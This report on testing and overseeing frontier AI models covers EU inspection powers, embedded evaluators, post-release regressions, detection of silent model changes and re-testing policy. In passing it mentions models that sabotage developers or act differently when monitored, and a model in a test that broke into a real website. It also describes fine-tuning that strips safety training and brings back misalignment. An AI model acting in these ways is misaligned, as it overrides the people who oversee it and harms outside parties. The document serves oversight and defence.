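European law allows surprise inspections of some AI systems. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers developers who try out high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before putting them on the market. Member states must give their authorities the power to inspect these trials without notice, on site or remotely. Under the EU's general rules on product safety, authorities can also visit companies unannounced and buy products under a cover identity.

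Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

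This is a much stronger position than a voluntary evaluator has, but the developer still has time to prepare, because the Commission's request must give its purpose and reasons and set a period for providing access. Where a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office also has the product-safety powers, which appear to include buying access under a cover identity. Those powers would let it test the product customers get, but not models the company is still training.

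As far as public documents show, nobody was running a regime of unannounced tests for frontier models by December 2026.

### Evaluators who are already inside

Embedded evaluators avoid part of the problem because they are already inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to time an assessment: when the developer chooses, at fixed intervals, after certain events, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents. It accepts periodic visits only as an interim arrangement.

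A company can stay on its best behaviour more easily for a fortnight than for a year. Evaluators who stay also learn how the company normally operates, so they notice when a monitor stops reporting or a training run disappears from the records. But their tests are not unannounced if they must ask permission to see each new model or log file, because each request gives the developer notice.

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Within days, over 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for:

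- evaluators whom the company doesn't own or govern, who do no other significant business with it, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings;
- several organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements;
- publication of methods and findings, with redactions only for narrow reasons and for a limited time;
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering results;
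- the access that senior staff have when they do comparable work, including private conversations with colleagues.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to start each assessment with a safety claim by the developer, such as a claim that training did not reward sabotage, and then try to confirm or refute it. This makes it harder to write a vague report, but a developer that chooses the claims also controls which issues go unchecked.

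Developers have their own conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. For a fault in monitoring, evaluators should also report how long the fault lasted.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong and who hold no shares in it. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

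### What the first arrangements allow

Evaluators had already worked inside both companies, but only for three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or get direct access to the infrastructure data. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

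On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

| Assessor | Task | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that work against their developers during training, tests and internal use | Conversations mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
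| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No published results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internal activity to monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

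These terms are clearly better than ten days with a finished model. METR can sample checkpoints and training transcripts from the run it studies and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo can examine training, which no covert test could do.

They also fall short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, so Transluce cannot run an unannounced test on a model outside the agreed set. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal models, which outsiders can't get any other way, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

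Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

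Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but considers it a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), where it discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

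Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks both run past the end of December 2026, so it is too early to judge what they find.

### Security, cost and capture

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or cause accidents. The worry about accidents is well founded. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which the model was supposed to attack a fictional website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, the fictional site's name matched a real address, and the model broke into the real site.

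Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk of leaks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor.

Security staff who can't tell an unannounced test from an attack may shut down a system that others rely on, or get so used to tests that they ignore a real attack. One person outside the tested team could hold the list of test dates and, when an alarm goes off, confirm whether a test caused it. That person would have to keep the dates secret from everyone else, including the AI agents that read the company's files.

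The main burden is people's time. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months, not counting the time of the OpenAI staff who answer its questions. Standard contracts and a permanent liaison would save some of that time. Automated tests on random dates take far less work once access is in place, which is a good reason to begin with them.

Capture is harder to prevent. An evaluator that depends on a company for money, access or future work has reasons to go easy on it, and unannounced visits don't help if the evaluator would prefer to find nothing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. This seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes one source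 of pressure, but OpenAI still decides whether Transluce returns.

Employees can feel the pressure too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could limit what embedded evaluators learn, because they get much of their information from conversations with employees.

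Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods between jobs, and other ways to pay auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests that payment matters a great deal. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

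Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund without controlling it. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can do this work and several already have agreements with the companies they would be judging.

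## Re-testing after release

Even a truly independent evaluator can only describe a model as it was when tested. After release, the developer may change what customers get without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year. Several things can change:

- the weights, through more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning;
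- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation;
- the serving software and hardware, which may run a compressed copy or send requests to different machines;
- settings, tools and memory, such as how long the model reasons by default;
- safeguards, which the developer may tighten or relax.

People also change how they use a model after its release. They share ways round its safeguards, connect it to better software and find new uses for it. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, so flattery from the model could do more harm than before.

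### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well in OpenAI's evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway.

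The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also measured thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users liked. OpenAI now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

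Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the company's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs disrupted how the model chose its next token, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

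Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that caused problems in Claude Code in spring 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short.

| Change | Introduced | Days until the developer began to reverse it | What earlier tests had shown |
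|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 4 | Good scores, and approval from trial users |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 | No sign of the decline that users reported |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 34 | Slightly weaker results with much less waiting |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 15 | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
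| Length limit in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 4 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Some of these tests failed because they examined a slightly different system from the one customers used. Anthropic tested its models regularly in 2025 but not continuously on the live service, where the misrouting happened. In 2026, an unrelated experiment hid the deleted-reasoning bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

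Other effects were too small for the tests to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would at first have fallen by no more than 0.8 percentage points. A broader set of evaluations later showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop on one of them. If testers give the old and new versions of a model separate sets of tasks, they need about 4,200 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true score from 60% to 57%.

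User complaints led to both of Anthropic's investigations. Developers can't rely on complaints to find dangerous abilities, because someone who gets better help with a cyberattack won't report it.

### Changed behaviour or changed ability

The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), shows how a re-test can mislead. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

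The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version labelled almost every number prime and the June version labelled almost every number composite, so the test didn't show that either could tell primes from composites. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly but were little evidence of its quality.

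The change in behaviour was still real, and it would have broken any customer's software that ran the code without removing the marks. To find out whether ability has also changed, testers need to use questions with both kinds of answer and repair trivial faults before scoring. To measure a propensity, they should leave the prompts and settings as customers have them.

### How an outsider can detect a silent change

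Outsiders usually can't see whether a developer has changed a model, but they can compare its answers on two dates. They collect several answers to each prompt in a fixed set, then repeat the process later with the same prompts and settings. They need several answers because a model that generates text partly at random gives different answers even when it hasn't changed.

Gao and colleagues, whose test of hosted Llama models came up earlier, measure how closely two answers to the same prompt agree by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then calculate

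$$D = \bar{k}_{11} + \bar{k}_{22} - 2\bar{k}_{12}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{11}$ is the average agreement between answers in the first set, $\bar{k}_{22}$ is the same average for the second set, and $\bar{k}_{12}$ is the average agreement between answers from different sets. If the model has not changed, $D$ should be close to zero.

For example, suppose a customer asks Wren the same yes-or-no question 20 times on 1 June and 20 times on 1 July. Wren answers yes 11 times in June and 19 times in July. Two June answers agree 48% of the time, two July answers 90%, and one from each month 54.5%, so

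$$D = 0.48 + 0.90 - 2 \times 0.545 = 0.29$$

To see whether chance could explain this, the customer can write the 40 answers on cards, shuffle them and deal them into two piles of 20. A value of $D$ this large comes up in about 0.8% of deals. Wren has probably changed, though the customer can't tell from one question how much or whether it matters.

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues compared 250 answers from each version, spread over 25 prompts, and accepted a 5% false alarm rate. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% for changes such as compressing the model. It also detected fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. Outsiders can therefore notice an update without guessing its purpose.

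Daily checks with this method take many queries. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost to about a thirtieth by looking for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, even after a small change in the weights. On an evenly split prompt, the same change can shift the output towards one of the two tokens. The researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found suitable prompts on most of the 131 services they tested.

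A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and answer them with the correct model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary requests. For each prompt, it compares one answer from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). Outsiders can't use this test on a model whose weights are secret, because they have no such copy.

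All these methods can miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. It also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, so a mismatch may be harmless. A fault that affects few requests is even harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 250 requests will include about two misrouted ones. Anthropic's system tended to keep a user on the same server, so testers should spread their requests over several accounts and times of day.

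An alarm shows only that the answers have changed, so it is a reason to re-test the model for safety. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that dangerous behaviour hasn't changed, because the prompts may never trigger it.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the customer compares Wren's answers with the June set every day, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If Wren never changes and the tests are independent, the customer will get about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Even a result as unusual as the one in the example would turn up by chance about three times a year.

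The customer could set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 7,300 per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, but each test would then need more answers to detect a real change. Alternatively, the customer could repeat the test immediately after an alarm and act only if the second test also raises one. This cuts false alarms to about one a year. If each test has a 77.4% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it 60% of the time on any one day. If the change lasts, the chance of confirming it within three days is about 94%.

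These figures are too optimistic if every test uses the same June answers. If those answers were unusual, the alarms would keep coming and the second test would often confirm the first. The customer should collect a larger set at the start, spread over several days, and save part of it for confirming alarms. Tests that remain valid however often someone checks them, like the betting method described earlier, suit long-term use better.

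### When further training undoes safety training

Further training can undo a model's safety training, even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Using the model doesn't weaken its safety training, because answering questions leaves the weights unchanged.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this on the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They first trained the models on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers, and finally on safe answers again, with 8,192 examples available for each stage. Another model judged the answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

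In the second stage, the models quickly returned to about the level of safety they had before the first stage, however long that stage had lasted. In a separate experiment, models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned refusals in many styles. The same pattern appeared when the second stage used only general, harmless instructions.

The third stage restored safe behaviour faster than the first had created it, and models that had originally received more safety training recovered faster. For a fair comparison, the researchers started the third stage from checkpoints that behaved almost exactly as the models had at the beginning, but these checkpoints still carried traces of the earlier training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the model's overall safety score had returned to its starting level, but each token of the original safe answers was on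 average about 40% more likely than before any safety training.

Bad behaviour can return in the same way. Huang and colleagues also made models broadly misaligned, then corrected them within a few training steps using harmless examples. A few steps of harmful training brought the misalignment back. They therefore warn against judging alignment by behaviour alone, because two models that behave the same may differ in how easily further training makes them dangerous.

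The models had at most 8 billion parameters and had received little safety training before the experiment. Huang and colleagues also studied only training on worked examples, so these changes may happen at a different speed in a large commercial model trained by reinforcement learning. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a customised model is as safe as the original.

If Wren's developer lets customers fine-tune the model, each customised version needs testing before use and after every further round of training. The developer can run a short automated test of harmful requests on every version and compare the results with the original Wren. It should also record each version's training history, because a version that was once misaligned and then corrected needs more testing after a small update than one that was never misaligned. Testers with access to the weights could fine-tune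 a copy on a few harmful examples and measure how quickly it becomes misaligned, compared with a model that has no history of misalignment. This method follows from Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they did not try it as an audit.

### The state of monitoring in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems organisations face when they monitor AI systems in use. The report (NIST AI 800-4) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories.

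| Category | What it checks | A gap or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few agreed baselines, and gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Records are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Whether the system serves its users well and openly | Little research on how users and AI systems influence each other |
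| Security | Whether it withstands attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it is good for people in general | Reports of single incidents miss harm spread over many people |

These categories help explain how a developer can monitor a great deal and still miss a problem. A company that watched only for attacks and equipment failures could easily have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which is a human-factors problem.

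A developer knows when it changes a model's weights but may not know what a business customer uses the model for, and the customer may not hear about the change. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, who should fix problems, and how often to re-test. For a growing capability, the formula for the longest safe gap at least gives an upper limit on the time between tests.

The report collects opinions and published work, but it doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. Its sources stop in mid-2025, and the largest developers have since added checks, including Anthropic's continuous tests on its live service. The lack of baselines is the easiest gap to fill, because anyone who depends on a model can save a set of its answers on the first day. People outside the developer can't collect those answers after it withdraws that version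 of the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues described models with public weights as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a re-test finds a dangerous ability in such a model, the developer can publish a warning and a safer successor, but people can keep using the old copy. They can also remove its filters and fine-tune it without telling anyone.

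Before release, the developer therefore has to allow for everything people may later learn to do with the model. In the earlier example, Wren was three doublings below the dangerous level, and new elicitation methods added about one doubling a year. If that rate continued, the same weights would reach the dangerous level in about three years. A developer that kept control of the weights could re-test Wren each year and withdraw it in time, but one that had published them could only warn people.

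Before publishing a model's weights, the developer should make a serious attempt to fine-tune the model for harm, with as much money and skill as a capable attacker would have. It shouldn't count refusals as a safeguard, given how quickly Huang and colleagues undid them. The developer can first offer the model as a service for a few months and study how people use it, which gives it time to find unexpected behaviour while it can still withdraw the model.

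Re-testing public models is still worthwhile. Published weights don't change, so anyone can repeat an old test on the same model and measure how much new methods have added. The results can help others prepare defences and help developers decide whether to publish the next model. But a test through a hosting company applies only to the version that company runs.

### Which changes require which tests

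A full re-test covers every dangerous capability with the best available elicitation, and includes long sessions and realistic tools. The assessment from before release gets older all the time, so a change that would have needed only a light test then may need a full one a year later. Developers should run a full re-test after any of these:

- a new model under the old name, a substantial round of reinforcement learning, or a change they can't fully describe;
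- new tools, permissions or memory that let the model act in new places, or much longer working times;
- the removal or serious weakening of a safeguard, and before any publication of the weights;
- a serious incident or a new elicitation method which shows that the last assessment badly underestimated the model;
- the end of the longest safe gap or the legal interval, even if nothing else has changed.

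A short test is usually enough after these:

- an edit to the system prompt;
- new hardware, serving software or compression;
- a lower default reasoning effort or a tighter filter;
- a small round of fine-tuning on well-understood data.

The short test should compare the old and new versions on the same few hundred prompts, including ordinary tasks and harmful requests, and add some tasks aimed at whatever changed. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the developer should fully re-test the affected skills or behaviours. The developer should also test several small changes together, even if each has passed alone, because OpenAI's separately approved changes may have produced the flattery only in combination. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also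 gradually rolls out changes that might make the model less capable.

Continuous monitoring can replace many repeated tests of ordinary behaviour. It covers far more sessions than any test could, observes the exact system customers use, and can reveal faults that no tester thought of. It can also show that people have started using the model in a new way, which may call for a test.

Monitoring can't replace capability tests, because it records only what users have asked for, and a dangerous skill may go unused until someone with bad intentions tries it. It also can't show how the model would behave with a tool it doesn't have yet. Privacy rules may keep staff from reading the sessions they need, as happened during Anthropic's 2025 investigation. By the time monitoring finds serious misuse, the harm may already have happened.
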